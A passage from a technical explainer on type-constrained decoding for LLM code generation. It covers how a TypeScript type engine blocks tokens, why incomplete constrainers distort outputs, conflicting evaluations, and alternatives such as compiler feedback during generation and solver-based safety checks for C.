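def reachable(current, goal, seen):
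    if current == goal:
        return True
    if current in seen:
        return False
    seen.add(current)
    for new_type in types_after_one_step(current):
        if prune(current, goal, new_type, seen):
            continue
        if reachable(new_type, goal, seen):
            return True
    return False
```

The engine keeps a state only if the search succeeds for at least one of its derivable types. The search ignores the arguments that operators and calls need. This is safe because the model can always write a simple value of the right type, such as `0`, `""` or `true`.

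Operator precedence, which determines what part of an expression an operator applies to, rules out some edges. For example, adding `.toString()` after `a * b` would convert only `b`, so the search can't use that edge to turn the product into a string.

### The parseInt example in full

CodeLlama has written `parseInt(num`, and this time `num` is the only variable whose name starts with those letters. The position requires a `string`, and the only derivable type is `number`. The search then proceeds as follows:

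1. `number` is not the goal, so the search marks it as seen and looks at its edges.
2. Multiplication leads back to `number`, which the search has already seen.
3. The member `toString` leads to `() => string`.
4. A call leads from `() => string` to `string`, which is the goal.

So `parseInt(num` can still become valid, and the engine was right to allow it. Mündler and colleagues compare five possible continuations:

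| Continuation | Engine's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | refuse | The statement can't end while a bracket is open |
| `ber` | refuse | This spells `number`, and no variable has that name |
| `()` | refuse | `num` is a number, and only functions can be called |
| `, 10)` | refuse | The comma would end the argument while it is a number |
| `.toString()` | accept | The argument becomes a string |

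A decoder that enforced only grammar would refuse the semicolon and accept the other four.

The engine keeps checking as the model writes the accepted continuation. After `.toString` without brackets, the argument is a function, so the engine still rejects a comma. Once the model adds the brackets, the argument is a string, and the model can write the `, 10)` that the engine rejected before.

### Valid programs that the engine blocks

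The constrainer is sound, meaning that it lets through only programs that TypeScript accepts, but it is not complete, because it also blocks some valid programs. No method can avoid this compromise for every type system. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for expressive typing rules in general, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether a text can still become a valid program. *ChopChop* (2025) describes a decoder that makes the opposite compromise for deeply nested types, where it may let an ill-typed program through.

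One cause of incompleteness is the `prune` step, without which the search might never end. In TypeScript, the `valueOf` member returns the object it belongs to, so for a number its type is `() => number`. As Mündler and colleagues model it, that function has its own `valueOf`, with the type `() => () => number`, and so on. Each type is new, so marking the types already seen doesn't stop the search.

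The pruning rule uses the depth of a type, which is the number of calls it takes to reach a type that isn't a function. That final type is the root. The type `number` has depth 0, `() => number` has depth 1, and both have `number` as their root. The search skips a type if it is deeper than both the current type and the goal, and the search has already reached its root. In the `parseInt` example, it skips `() => number` but follows `() => string`, because `string` is a new root. The rule can miss a route through a complicated function type. Mündler and colleagues argue that such types are rare in practice, but they have no proof that the search finds every useful route.

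Missing language features matter more. The 2025 prototype doesn't support type declarations, user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file. It therefore couldn't work with the `Model` and `Action` types of EmojiPaint, or with a validated `Age` type in the style of TypePilot. It also requires some type annotations that TypeScript leaves optional, such as the return type of every function.

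In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary code these gaps exclude. The engine's own type checker rejected 982 (23 per cent) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that TypeScript's compiler had accepted.

One of the rejected programs counts palindromes, numbers that read the same backwards. It calls a function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows. A constrained model can write `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts that way, but the engine blocks the `P`, since `isPalindrome` is not yet defined. In the case Biagiola and colleagues describe, the model wrote `isNaN` instead and later defined a palindrome function that the program never called, so the code was well-typed but wrong.

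An engine could allow any unknown name on the assumption that a definition will follow, but it would then catch invented or misspelt function names only at the end of the file. It is simpler to tell the model to define helper functions before using them, although the model may not comply.

The prototype accepts casts to `any`, which would let code pass `num` as an argument without converting it. An implementer may want to leave casts out of the engine's grammar. Doing so makes the constrainer slightly less complete, but it mostly excludes programs that a strict team would reject anyway.

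### The guarantee holds only if generation ends

Every state of a prefix automaton has at least one continuation that leads to a valid program, but the model might not write it. The model can keep adding valid pieces until the software stops it.

Mündler and colleagues show this happening with CodeLlama 34B. The model tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The engine blocked the call, so the model generated `.toString` instead, then kept adding calls that split, reversed and joined the text again. Each call was well-typed, but the expression never ended. The software stops after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, leaving an unfinished program that doesn't compile.

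They suggest limiting the complexity of expressions to break such loops. The engine could also complete the program itself, because its search shows that a valid ending exists. But an ending made of values like `0` and `""` would satisfy the type checker without doing the task, so reporting a failure would be safer.

The implementation can also differ from the language it imitates. Excluding runs that hit a limit, Biagiola and colleagues found that 0.69 per cent of the constrained programs were still invalid. The soundness proof covers a small core language, while the running system handles many more TypeScript features. Teams using constrained decoding should still run the real compiler on the finished program.

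### Running time and engineering work

The engine intervenes rarely but has to check every token. Mündler and colleagues report that the median time per program rose by 39.1 per cent on HumanEval and 52.1 per cent on MBPP, averaged over six models. The six HumanEval increases they list average only about 34 per cent, so the 39.1 per cent figure may be slightly too high. The median program took between 5 and 12 seconds. The engine was written in unoptimised Python, and a faster language would probably reduce the overhead considerably. The medians barely reflect the runs that got stuck in a loop and used the full five minutes.

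Writing the engine is a bigger obstacle. The prototype has 11,249 lines of Python and about 400 tests, and its developers repeatedly compared its behaviour with the official compiler's. The engine could reuse almost none of the more than 427,000 lines in TypeScript's compiler, because that code is written for finished programs. Someone also has to update the engine whenever the language changes. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues knew of no constrained decoder for Rust. Rust's compiler has over 600,000 lines of relevant code, and the language's rules about references to memory are especially hard to check in unfinished programs.

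Li and colleagues made the task easier by designing a simpler language, sLua, which is a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua. They used it to generate new mechanics for a video game. Their engine keeps a tree of small parsers, with one branch for each way of reading the text so far, and removes a branch when new text contradicts it. In sLua a variable's type comes before its value, so few branches are open at any time. Li and colleagues say the engine can still produce every correct sLua program. This approach suits a company that needs short scripts for one application, but it is little help to a team with a large codebase in TypeScript or Java.

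The loop must also be able to read and change the model's token probabilities before each draw. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Commercial APIs generally return only tokens that have already been drawn, so a customer can't add a type engine, though the provider could. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer something similar for JSON, a standard data format, but JSON's rules are much simpler than a type system's.

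### Checking unfinished code with the ordinary compiler

Constrained decoding has another drawback, which faster software wouldn't remove. The engine refuses a token without giving the model a reason, and the model can't go back and change what it has already written. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues illustrate this with a Rust function that does three things:

1. It creates a reference to the first few characters of a message.
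2. It deletes those characters from the message.
3. It uses the reference.

Rust forbids changing the message while such a reference is still in use. The conflict becomes unavoidable at the third step, but the right fix is for the function to copy the characters in the first. A constrained decoder could only block the use of the reference and push the model towards an unlikely alternative. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) makes the related criticism that blocking excludes ill-typed programs but doesn't teach the model the type system, so the model may instead write a well-typed program that is also wrong.

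Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues propose turning the unfinished program into a complete one that the ordinary compiler can check. They call this sealing. Their tool works for Rust, but the idea is easy to see in the TypeScript example. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num,`. Sealing would fill in the missing argument with a placeholder that fits any type, and close the open brackets:

```typescript
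declare function hole<T>(): T;     // stands for a value of any type

function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num, hole()) === hole();
}
```

The compiler reports that `num` is not a string. Since it accepts the placeholders anywhere, the error must come from the model's own code. For `parseInt(num` without the comma, sealing would have to leave `num` out of the check, because the model might add `.toString()` next.

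The software then stops the model, adds the partial program and the error message to the prompt, and runs the model again. This needs only an API that streams the model's output. Because the model can rewrite earlier lines, it can make the copy that the Rust function needs.

Sealing also reverses the priorities of constrained decoding. A constrained decoder must never accept a dead end, because it can't go back. A sealing tool can miss an error for a while, since a later check or the final compilation will catch it, but it should never reject code that could still become valid. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved that their method never rejects such code in a small language modelled on Rust, and they argue informally that the same holds for Rust itself.

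The tool that seals Rust programs has about 5,000 lines, less than half the size of the TypeScript engine, because it relies on the compiler for most of the work. To test how early the tool finds errors, 961 faulty files were replayed at the speed at which a model would write them. Half the time, the tool reported the first error within 3 lines of its location, compared with 89 lines for a compiler that waits for the whole file. The slowest quarter of reports came at least 25 lines late, and nine in ten of those involved names or functions that didn't exist. The tool has to tolerate an unknown name until the end of the file, in case the model defines it later.

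## Deciding when to block tokens: two experiments that disagree

Blocking ill-typed code as the model writes it should produce more programs that compile, but may not produce more that work, because the TypeScript engine also blocks some valid code. Two evaluations of that engine used the same six models and reached opposite conclusions.

### Gains from regenerating failed programs

Mündler and colleagues tested their engine on TypeScript versions of HumanEval (159 problems, four attempts each) and MBPP (384 problems, one attempt each). They used three tasks. In synthesis, the model received a description and a function header. In translation, it received a Python function to rewrite. In repair, it received a program that had failed to compile in synthesis, along with the compiler's error message. Every model tried to repair all 540 such programs.

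For comparison, they estimated the most that a syntax-only constrainer could achieve by assuming that it would fix every program with a syntax error. Adding up the six models' results gives these numbers of programs that failed to compile:

| Task | Benchmark | No constraints | Ideal syntax constraints | Type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | HumanEval | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| Synthesis | MBPP | 248 | 233 | 117 |
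| Translation | MBPP | 407 | 371 | 217 |
| Repair | HumanEval | 577 | 541 | 253 |
| Repair | MBPP | 696 | 667 | 351 |

In HumanEval translation, type constraints cut every model's compilation errors by at least 54.8 per cent. They removed far more errors than syntax constraints could have.

The share of programs that passed the tests rose in relative terms by an average of 3.5 per cent in synthesis, 5.0 per cent in translation and 37.0 per cent in repair. In absolute terms, about 2, 3 and 8 more programs in every 100 passed, respectively. The relative gain in repair is large partly because the models started from a low base. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 11.6 to 20.9 per cent on HumanEval repair.

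Stronger models made better use of the constraints. Of the 26 synthesis programs by Gemma 2 27B that compiled only after regeneration, 17 also passed their tests. For Qwen2.5 32B it was 15 of 21. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the pass rates imply only about 15 of 99. When a weak model makes a type error, its program often has the wrong approach to the problem too, and correcting the types doesn't fix that.

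### Losses from constraining every program

Biagiola and colleagues ran the same engine on HumanEval ten times for each model and setting. They used three temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. On MBPP they tested only the weakest and strongest models. In total they generated about 104,000 programs. These are the HumanEval results at the lowest temperature, 0.1, in per cent:

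| Model | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

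Unconstrained generation passed more tests in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature. The difference ranged from 1.4 to 10 percentage points and was statistically significant in 22 of the combinations.

More surprisingly, constrained programs compiled less often in 15 of the 24 combinations. Biagiola and colleagues counted unfinished programs as failures, and the constrained models often reached the token or time limit. For Qwen2.5 32B at temperature 0.1, this happened in 3.5 per cent of constrained runs and almost never in unconstrained ones. The constrainer also crashed on some of Qwen's programs. About 7 of the 10 points that Qwen lost came from failures to compile, and the other 3 came from programs that compiled but gave wrong answers.

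### Why the results differ

Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without constraints. If the program didn't compile, they generated a new one with constraints and reported that instead. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from its first token.

Under the 2025 method, constraints can't lower the pass rate, because a program that doesn't compile would fail its tests anyway. The absence of losses across models and tasks therefore follows from the design, and only the size of the gains is informative.

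Mündler and colleagues chose this design because the engine doesn't support all of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate how well one that did would work. An engine with full support would never interfere with a program that compiles, so keeping those programs unchanged is a reasonable way to imitate one. Their figures are an estimate for an engine that nobody has built yet, while Biagiola and colleagues measured the existing one.

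The 2025 evaluation gave each failed program a second attempt with constraints but gave the unconstrained baseline no second attempt, so some of the reported gain may come from trying again. On HumanEval, the pass rates imply that Qwen's constrained second attempts turned about 14 of its 17 failures into working programs. An ordinary second attempt might have done nearly as well, since Qwen's ordinary first attempts passed 80 per cent of the time, although the failures probably involved harder problems than average.

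The replication also makes it possible to count how often the engine gets in the way. Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,770 unconstrained HumanEval programs across all runs and temperatures:

- 539 didn't compile, so constraints might have helped.
- 982 compiled, but the engine's own type checker rejected them.
- 3,249 compiled, and the engine accepted them too.

The engine would have interfered with nearly twice as many valid programs as invalid ones. Some of the 982 programs were incorrect, but constraining them could only risk breaking working code.

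### How blocking one name produces a wrong program

One of the 982 is the palindrome program, which calls its helper function before defining it. A simplified version counts the even and odd palindromes up to a limit:

```typescript
function countPalindromes(limit: number): number[] {
  let even = 0, odd = 0;
  for (let k = 1; k <= limit; k++) {
    if (!isPalindrome(k)) continue;   // skip numbers that aren't palindromes
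    if (k % 2 === 0) even++; else odd++;
  }
  return [even, odd];
}

function isPalindrome(value: number): boolean {
  const digits = value.toString();
  return digits === digits.split('').reverse().join('');
}
```

The engine blocks the early call to `isPalindrome`, and the model writes `isNaN` instead. `isNaN` tests whether a value is "not a number", which is false for every `k` in the loop. The loop skips every number, so the model's function always returns `[0, 0]`. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it reached a limit.

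The engine would have allowed the model to define `isPalindrome` first, but the model makes that choice at the top of the file, and token blocking can't go back. Suppose the model defines the helper last in 90 per cent of its programs and first in 10 per cent. If a team discarded every program the engine rejected and asked for another, nearly all the accepted programs would define the helper first. With token blocking, 90 per cent of runs still start without the helper and get stuck at `is`.

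Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If the model would write an accepted program with probability p, then token blocking changes that probability to

p / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Here aₜ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. Suppose that after `is`, aₜ is only 0.001, all of it on `NaN`. Without blocking, the program with `isNaN` has a probability of 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. Dividing by aₜ raises this to 0.9. Blocking doesn't affect the program that defines the helper first, so its probability stays at 0.1. A program that the model would almost never write has become its most common one.

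Biagiola and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring the probability the model assigned to each finished program. At temperature 0.1, averaged over models and benchmarks, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22 per cent of problems and more probable on 2 per cent. The least probable programs were those that ran into a limit. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference disappeared on problems where both methods produced a correct solution. Biagiola and colleagues call this distortion "incompleteness bias", because it arises when the constrainer rejects valid code.

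The same formula shows when blocking is harmless. Each aₜ is at most 1, so dividing by them can't make an accepted program less likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that blocking can't reduce accuracy if the constraint allows the correct answer and the prompt stays the same. The argument also applies to programming problems, which have many correct answers. The pass rate can fall by at most the share of the model's programs that are correct but rejected by the constrainer, assuming the constrainer doesn't crash or use up the time limit.

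### Three languages and their overlap

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of programs:

- The model language, L_M, contains the programs that the model writes with more than some small probability.
- The target language, L_T, contains the programs that the team would accept as valid, such as all TypeScript programs that compile.
- The constrained language, L_C, contains the programs that the constrainer allows.

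They measure the overlap as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one:

A = |L_M ∩ L_C ∩ L_T| / |L_M ∪ L_C ∪ L_T|

In this paper, "alignment" (A) means only the overlap between these sets, not whether an AI system shares human values.

For example, suppose a model writes ten different programs, eight of them valid. The constrainer allows six of the valid programs and blocks both invalid ones. If the target language has four more valid programs that the model never writes, the union has 14 programs and A is 6/14, or about 0.43.

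The harm comes from the two valid programs that the constrainer blocks. The four that the model never writes also lower A, but they don't affect the output. Nobody can calculate A for TypeScript anyway, because it contains infinitely many programs. In their experiments, Biagiola and colleagues instead use the share of the model's programs that pass the constrainer's checks, which is more useful because it counts only programs that the model writes.

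A constrainer only needs to support the language features that the model uses. One that supports only Java 8 is good enough for a model trained only on Java 8, even if the compiler accepts Java 25. The missing features start to matter when the model learns to use them.

### Training the model to fit the constrainer

If the constrainer rejects code that the model tends to write, a team can extend the constrainer or train the model to write differently. Biagiola and colleagues tried training Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B. They selected problems on which fewer than 10 per cent of a model's solutions passed the engine's type checker, which made up about a quarter of each benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing the checker and 0 otherwise.

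The share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that the engine accepted rose from 72 to 92 per cent. The percentages that passed the tests, before and after training, were:

| Model and benchmark | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 → 32.8 | 32.0 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 → 48.5 | 44.9 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 → 82.0 | 72.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 → 80.1 | 70.1 → 76.3 |

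Training recovered more than half of the loss for Qwen. For Gemma on HumanEval, it closed the gap almost entirely by making unconstrained generation worse. Biagiola and colleagues blame the reward, which did not depend on whether a program worked.

Training did not make constraining worthwhile. In every row, the original model without constraints beat the trained model with them. The evaluation also included the problems used for training, so the improvement from training could be smaller on new problems. Training a model to avoid valid language features makes sense only if the team has another reason to use that constrainer.

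### A complete constrainer for TOML

Nobody has a complete type constrainer for TypeScript, so Biagiola and colleagues used a simpler language, TOML, to test whether incompleteness was the problem. TOML is a format for configuration files, with lines such as `port = 8080`. They wrote a grammar that accepts every valid TOML file, then made four incomplete versions by removing one feature from each. The models wrote each of 100 TOML files ten times, from a description of what the file should contain. The table gives the percentage that matched the reference file exactly.

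| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar improved Gemma's score by 54 per cent and Qwen2.5's by 2.5 per cent. It made no difference to Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never made a syntax mistake. With the complete grammar, the smallest model beat Qwen2.5, which has about 16 times as many parameters.

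Forbidding the space before the equals sign reduced Qwen3-Coder-Next's score by 97 per cent, mostly because its runs no longer finished in time. The restriction is trivial to a language designer, since `port= 8080` means the same as `port = 8080`, but models usually write that space, so the constrainer interferes on almost every line. Comments and dotted keys matter more to the language, yet removing them barely lowered the score, presumably because these tasks rarely need them. The harm depends on how often the model uses the missing feature, which a list of unsupported features doesn't show.

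Biagiola and colleagues recommend putting soundness before completeness when a constrainer can't have both, but their TOML results suggest the opposite for most teams. The complete grammar helped even though it was unsound, since it allowed files that define the same key twice. A parser or compiler can catch the remaining errors afterwards, but no later check can recover a good program that the constrainer blocked.

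### What carries over to newer models

The six models in both TypeScript evaluations date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer type errors in short exercises, so constraints have fewer errors to fix, as with Qwen3-Coder-Next and TOML. The exact gains and losses measured on the older models are therefore poor estimates for current models.

Compilation errors are still common in harder coding tasks. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models from 2026 on two Rust tasks: translating C libraries and writing small programs that depend on a recently changed library function. Without compiler feedback, between 46 and 90 per cent of outputs failed to compile, depending on the model and task. They then compared ordinary compiler feedback on finished files with the sealing method, which checks unfinished code and restarts the model with an error message. They allowed both methods up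 to 20 rounds of feedback for translation and 15 for the library task.

| Model and task | Passes tests, no feedback | Feedback on finished files | Feedback during writing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 32.0 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed library | 43.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, translation | 23.7 | 39.9 | 53.9 |
| GLM 5.2, changed library | 20.0 | 53.3 | 71.7 |

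Compiler feedback helped Opus a great deal, but getting it earlier added very little. Kimi and GLM, two open-weight models, gained much more from early feedback on these tasks, though GLM gained nothing from it in translation. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the share of outputs that didn't compile fell from 65.9 per cent to 20.7 per cent with ordinary feedback and to 13.1 per cent with early feedback. Checking during generation also saved time on average, because the models didn't have to finish files that could never compile.

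A similar method works with small models. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) run the compiler whenever the model finishes a statement, block or function. If the check fails, their software deletes the last statement and shows the model the error. If the same error comes back, it deletes the surrounding block or function, since the cause may be earlier in the code. With Qwen3-4B, repairing finished programs got 72.3 per cent of C-to-Rust translations and 33.3 per cent of JavaScript-to-TypeScript translations through the compiler's checks. With the same token budget, checking during generation raised these rates to 82.0 and 46.0 per cent. The TypeScript programs had no tests, so it is unknown whether they worked.

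None of these experiments includes a type constrainer, so there is no direct evidence on how token blocking would affect the strongest models of late 2026. An incomplete constrainer probably still does harm, because newer models can still do badly under unusual constraints, as Qwen3-Coder-Next did. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-nano scored about 3 points lower on maths problems when the prompt asked for an answer in XML, a text format with labelled sections. The model scored 59 points lower when the decoder enforced the format. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception among the recent commercial models tested, but a team would have to test its own model to find out whether it is another.

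### When to constrain

The disagreement between the two TypeScript evaluations leads to a simple rule. Let e be the share of ordinary programs that fail to compile, and r the chance that constrained generation turns such a failure into a working program. Let h be the share of programs that would have worked but that the constrainer spoils. If r is about the same either way, the pass rate changes by:

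- e × r − h when every program is constrained from the start
- e × r when only the failures are regenerated

For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, e was 539 out of 4,770, or 11.3 per cent. In the 2025 evaluation, constraints turned about 7 of this model's 103 failures into working programs, so r was about 7 per cent and e × r was about 0.8 points. In the replication, the pass rate fell by an average of 2.5 points, so h must have been about 3.3 points. These figures are rough and come from different runs, but they show how the same engine can help in one design and hurt in the other.

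Before using a constrainer, a team can estimate h by having the model write a sample of programs without constraints, keeping those that pass the tests, and running the constrainer's checker on them. By the argument in Nguyen and colleagues' proof, blocking can lower the pass rate by at most the rejected programs' share of the whole sample, apart from losses to crashes and timeouts.

Constraining from the start makes sense when that share is close to zero and the model often breaks the rules, because it avoids writing a program, discarding it and starting again. This mostly applies to small models writing configuration files or short scripts in a simple language, such as sLua, which Li and colleagues designed to suit their constrainer.

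If the constrainer rejects a noticeable share of good programs but compilation failures are common, it is better to regenerate only the failures with constraints. The new prompt should include the failed program and the compiler's errors, as in the repair task, where constraints brought the largest gains. Results from Reddy and colleagues on other tasks give this approach some support. When models wrote a free draft, then a constrained answer with the draft in the prompt, average accuracy was 43.5 per cent, up from 32.9 per cent with constraints alone. The team should also compare constrained regeneration with an ordinary retry that uses the same amount of computing.

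Token blocking isn't worth the trouble when the model rarely makes type errors. If 2 per cent of programs fail to compile and blocking fixes half of them, only one more program in 100 compiles, and the team has to build and maintain an engine with thousands of lines of code. Blocking also won't work if the model's API doesn't expose token probabilities or the codebase relies on features that the engine doesn't support. At least one of these conditions applies to most teams that use a leading commercial model on a large TypeScript, Java or Rust codebase, so compiler feedback is the better choice for them.

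## Enforcing stronger properties than ordinary types

Compiler feedback and token blocking can enforce only the rules in a type system. In most languages, those rules leave out common causes of crashes and nearly everything about whether a program gives the right answer. The same techniques work with stronger rules, but those are harder to check, and someone has to write them.

### From types to specifications

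In C, `16 / num` is well-typed for any integer `num`, including 0. A pointer, which holds the memory address of a value, is well-typed even when it is `NULL` and points to nothing. Dividing an integer by zero and reading through a null pointer are both undefined behaviour, which means the C standard sets no limits on what the program does next. A function that should return the largest number in a list is also well-typed even if it always returns 0.

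Refinement types can exclude the bad values. If the second argument of division has the type {d : Int | d ≠ 0}, the checker accepts `16 / num` only where it can prove that `num` isn't 0. Suppose the line before is `if (num == 0) return;`. The environment then contains the fact that num ≠ 0. To use this fact, the checker usually calls an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a counterexample, which here would be a number with

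num ≠ 0 and num = 0

No number satisfies both the condition from the earlier line and num = 0, so the division is safe. Without the earlier line, only num = 0 remains, and the solver finds the counterexample 0. This proof covers every value before the program runs, whereas a smart constructor such as `Age.from` tests one value at a time at run time.

In a language with dependent types, a type can refer to any value in the program, so it can state almost any mathematical claim. Lean is a language of this kind. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give a rule for a bank's software that looks roughly like this:

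```lean
theorem new_account_is_empty :
    ∀ (id : AccountId) (ledger : Ledger),
      accountExists id ledger = false →
      getBalance id (createAccount id ledger) = some 0 := by
  sorry
```

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement such as "for every account number and every ledger, creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of 0" is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a Lean proof is therefore type checking. Lean's kernel determines whether the expression e has type T in the context Γ, written Γ ⊢ e : T, as TypeScript's checker does for `parseInt(num, 10)`, except that T is a theorem. In Lean, `sorry` marks a proof that nobody has written yet.

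Program verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Stainless (for Scala) keep the ordinary types and add conditions to each function. In Dafny, a function that finds the largest number could start like this:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, so callers must pass a non-empty list. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, so the result must be in the list and no number in the list can be larger. The verifier turns the code and the conditions into formulas for a solver. Loops usually also need an invariant, a statement that holds before every round of the loop, such as "`result` is the largest number read so far". Finding invariants is often the hardest part of a proof.

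### Pruning the possible completions

*ChopChop* describes a constrained decoder that can enforce properties other than types. A programmer supplies the language's grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break a rule.

The introductory example is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, such as `5+7`. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. After each proposed token, the decoder does the following:

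1. It splits the text into pieces. The last number may be finished, or it may be the start of a longer one.
2. It builds the set of all programs that begin this way. The set is infinite, but a short recursive definition describes it, because every sum is either a number or a smaller sum plus a number.
3. It applies the pruners. One keeps only numbers that end in an odd digit, and another keeps only sums with an even total.
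4. It checks whether any program is left.

If the model proposes another `+`, the number ends as 2, which is even, so no valid completion remains and the decoder rejects the token. The decoder would accept a second `2`, because the sum could still become `1+221`.

For TypeScript's types, no pruner can remove every ill-typed program and keep every well-typed one, because no recursive definition of this kind describes exactly the set of well-typed programs. The pruner in *ChopChop* keeps every well-typed program but also some ill-typed ones, so the finished program still needs an ordinary type check.

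A more unusual rule requires the output to be equivalent to a given formula. In one experiment, the model had to reorganise a formula, for example by naming its parts, without changing its value. Software used rules such as x + y = y + x to compute a large set of equivalent formulas, and the decoder restricted the model's output to that set. Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were tested on 10 formulas at five temperatures. Of the 150 runs in each condition, 26 succeeded without constraints, 39 with grammar constraints and 124 with the equivalence rule.

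Grammar constraints helped so little partly because English could be parsed as code. CodeLlama 7B wrote a sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version", and the grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. The equivalence rule rejects such a sentence because its words are undefined variables, which can't appear in an equivalent formula.

The general method did less well on types. In 1,080 runs on simple TypeScript tasks, 781 programs compiled without constraints, 932 with the type pruner, and 1,035 with the engine that Mündler and colleagues wrote specially for TypeScript. That engine supports more of the language. Grammar constraints alone reduced the number to 651 because the grammar excluded many valid programs, another case of incompleteness bias. The type pruner was also slow, adding between 107 and 173 milliseconds to each token with CodeLlama 13B, which otherwise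 took about 81 milliseconds per token.

### Using a solver on unfinished C code

Whether a division is safe depends on the values that variables can have at that point, and a set of programs that kept track of every possible value would be enormous. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, therefore leave such questions to a solver. Their main example is this unfinished C function:

```c
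void foo(int num) {
  int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *x = 16 / num;
```

`malloc` requests memory and returns its address, or `NULL` if it can't provide any. The last line writes to that address, so it fails if `x` is `NULL`, and the division fails if `num` is 0. Nothing the model adds afterwards can help, because the error has already happened by then. The decoder has to refuse the unsafe code as the model writes it:

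1. Each grammar rule comes with conditions. A division e₁ / e₂ requires e₂ ≠ 0, and `*x` requires x ≠ NULL.
2. The software collects these conditions, together with the facts that hold on each path through the code. It puts a placeholder wherever the model hasn't written anything yet.
3. The solver determines whether some way of filling the placeholders makes the program safe for every input.

In the example, no fact excludes x = NULL or num = 0, so every completion is unsafe. Now suppose the model first writes `if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;`. A counterexample on the last line would have to satisfy

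x ≠ NULL and num ≠ 0 and (x = NULL or num = 0)

This is impossible, so the decoder accepts the line. It would also accept a version of the function that never released the memory, because the prototype has no rule against that.

Solvers sometimes run out of time, and the decoder must then refuse the token or continue without an answer. Refusing keeps the guarantee that every accepted token has been proved, but it blocks good code whenever the solver is slow. Continuing lets the model make progress, and a later successful check covers everything written up to that point. But if the later check fails, any token since the last successful check could be responsible, and the prototype can't go back to replace it.

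In their evaluation, Maghera and colleagues had CodeLlama 13B write C functions for 77 tasks at three temperatures and gave the solver five seconds for each query. Of 11,804 queries, 43 per cent showed that the token was unsafe, 34 per cent showed that a safe completion existed, and 23 per cent timed out. The solver typically needed a millisecond or two to rule out an unsafe token, but between one and two seconds to confirm that a safe completion existed. Maghera and colleagues call checking individual tokens mostly infeasible.

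The researchers don't report how many of the finished programs were safe, so the evidence that the method works consists of examples. In one, the model wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, and later wrote code that read from the array. When the researchers deleted the `assert` line, the decoder blocked the bracket in `arr[`. The model had more trouble with `*arr`. After writing the asterisk, the model had to continue with something safe to read, and it usually got stuck.

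### Checking one statement at a time

Most of the timeouts happened in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the index could be `i`, `i + 1` or anything else that starts with `i`, and the solver has to allow for all of them. A complete statement has only one reading. This favours checking whole statements, as Zhou and colleagues do when translating C programs to Rust. Their method, decoding-time verification, can use any tool that gives a definite pass or fail.

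The software sometimes deletes more than the last statement. For example, suppose a program passes a message to a function and then prints the message. In Rust, passing the message gives up ownership of it, so the compiler reports an error at the print statement. Rewriting that statement can't fix the error, because the earlier call has to pass a copy. When the same error returns, the software deletes the enclosing block so the model can rewrite the call.

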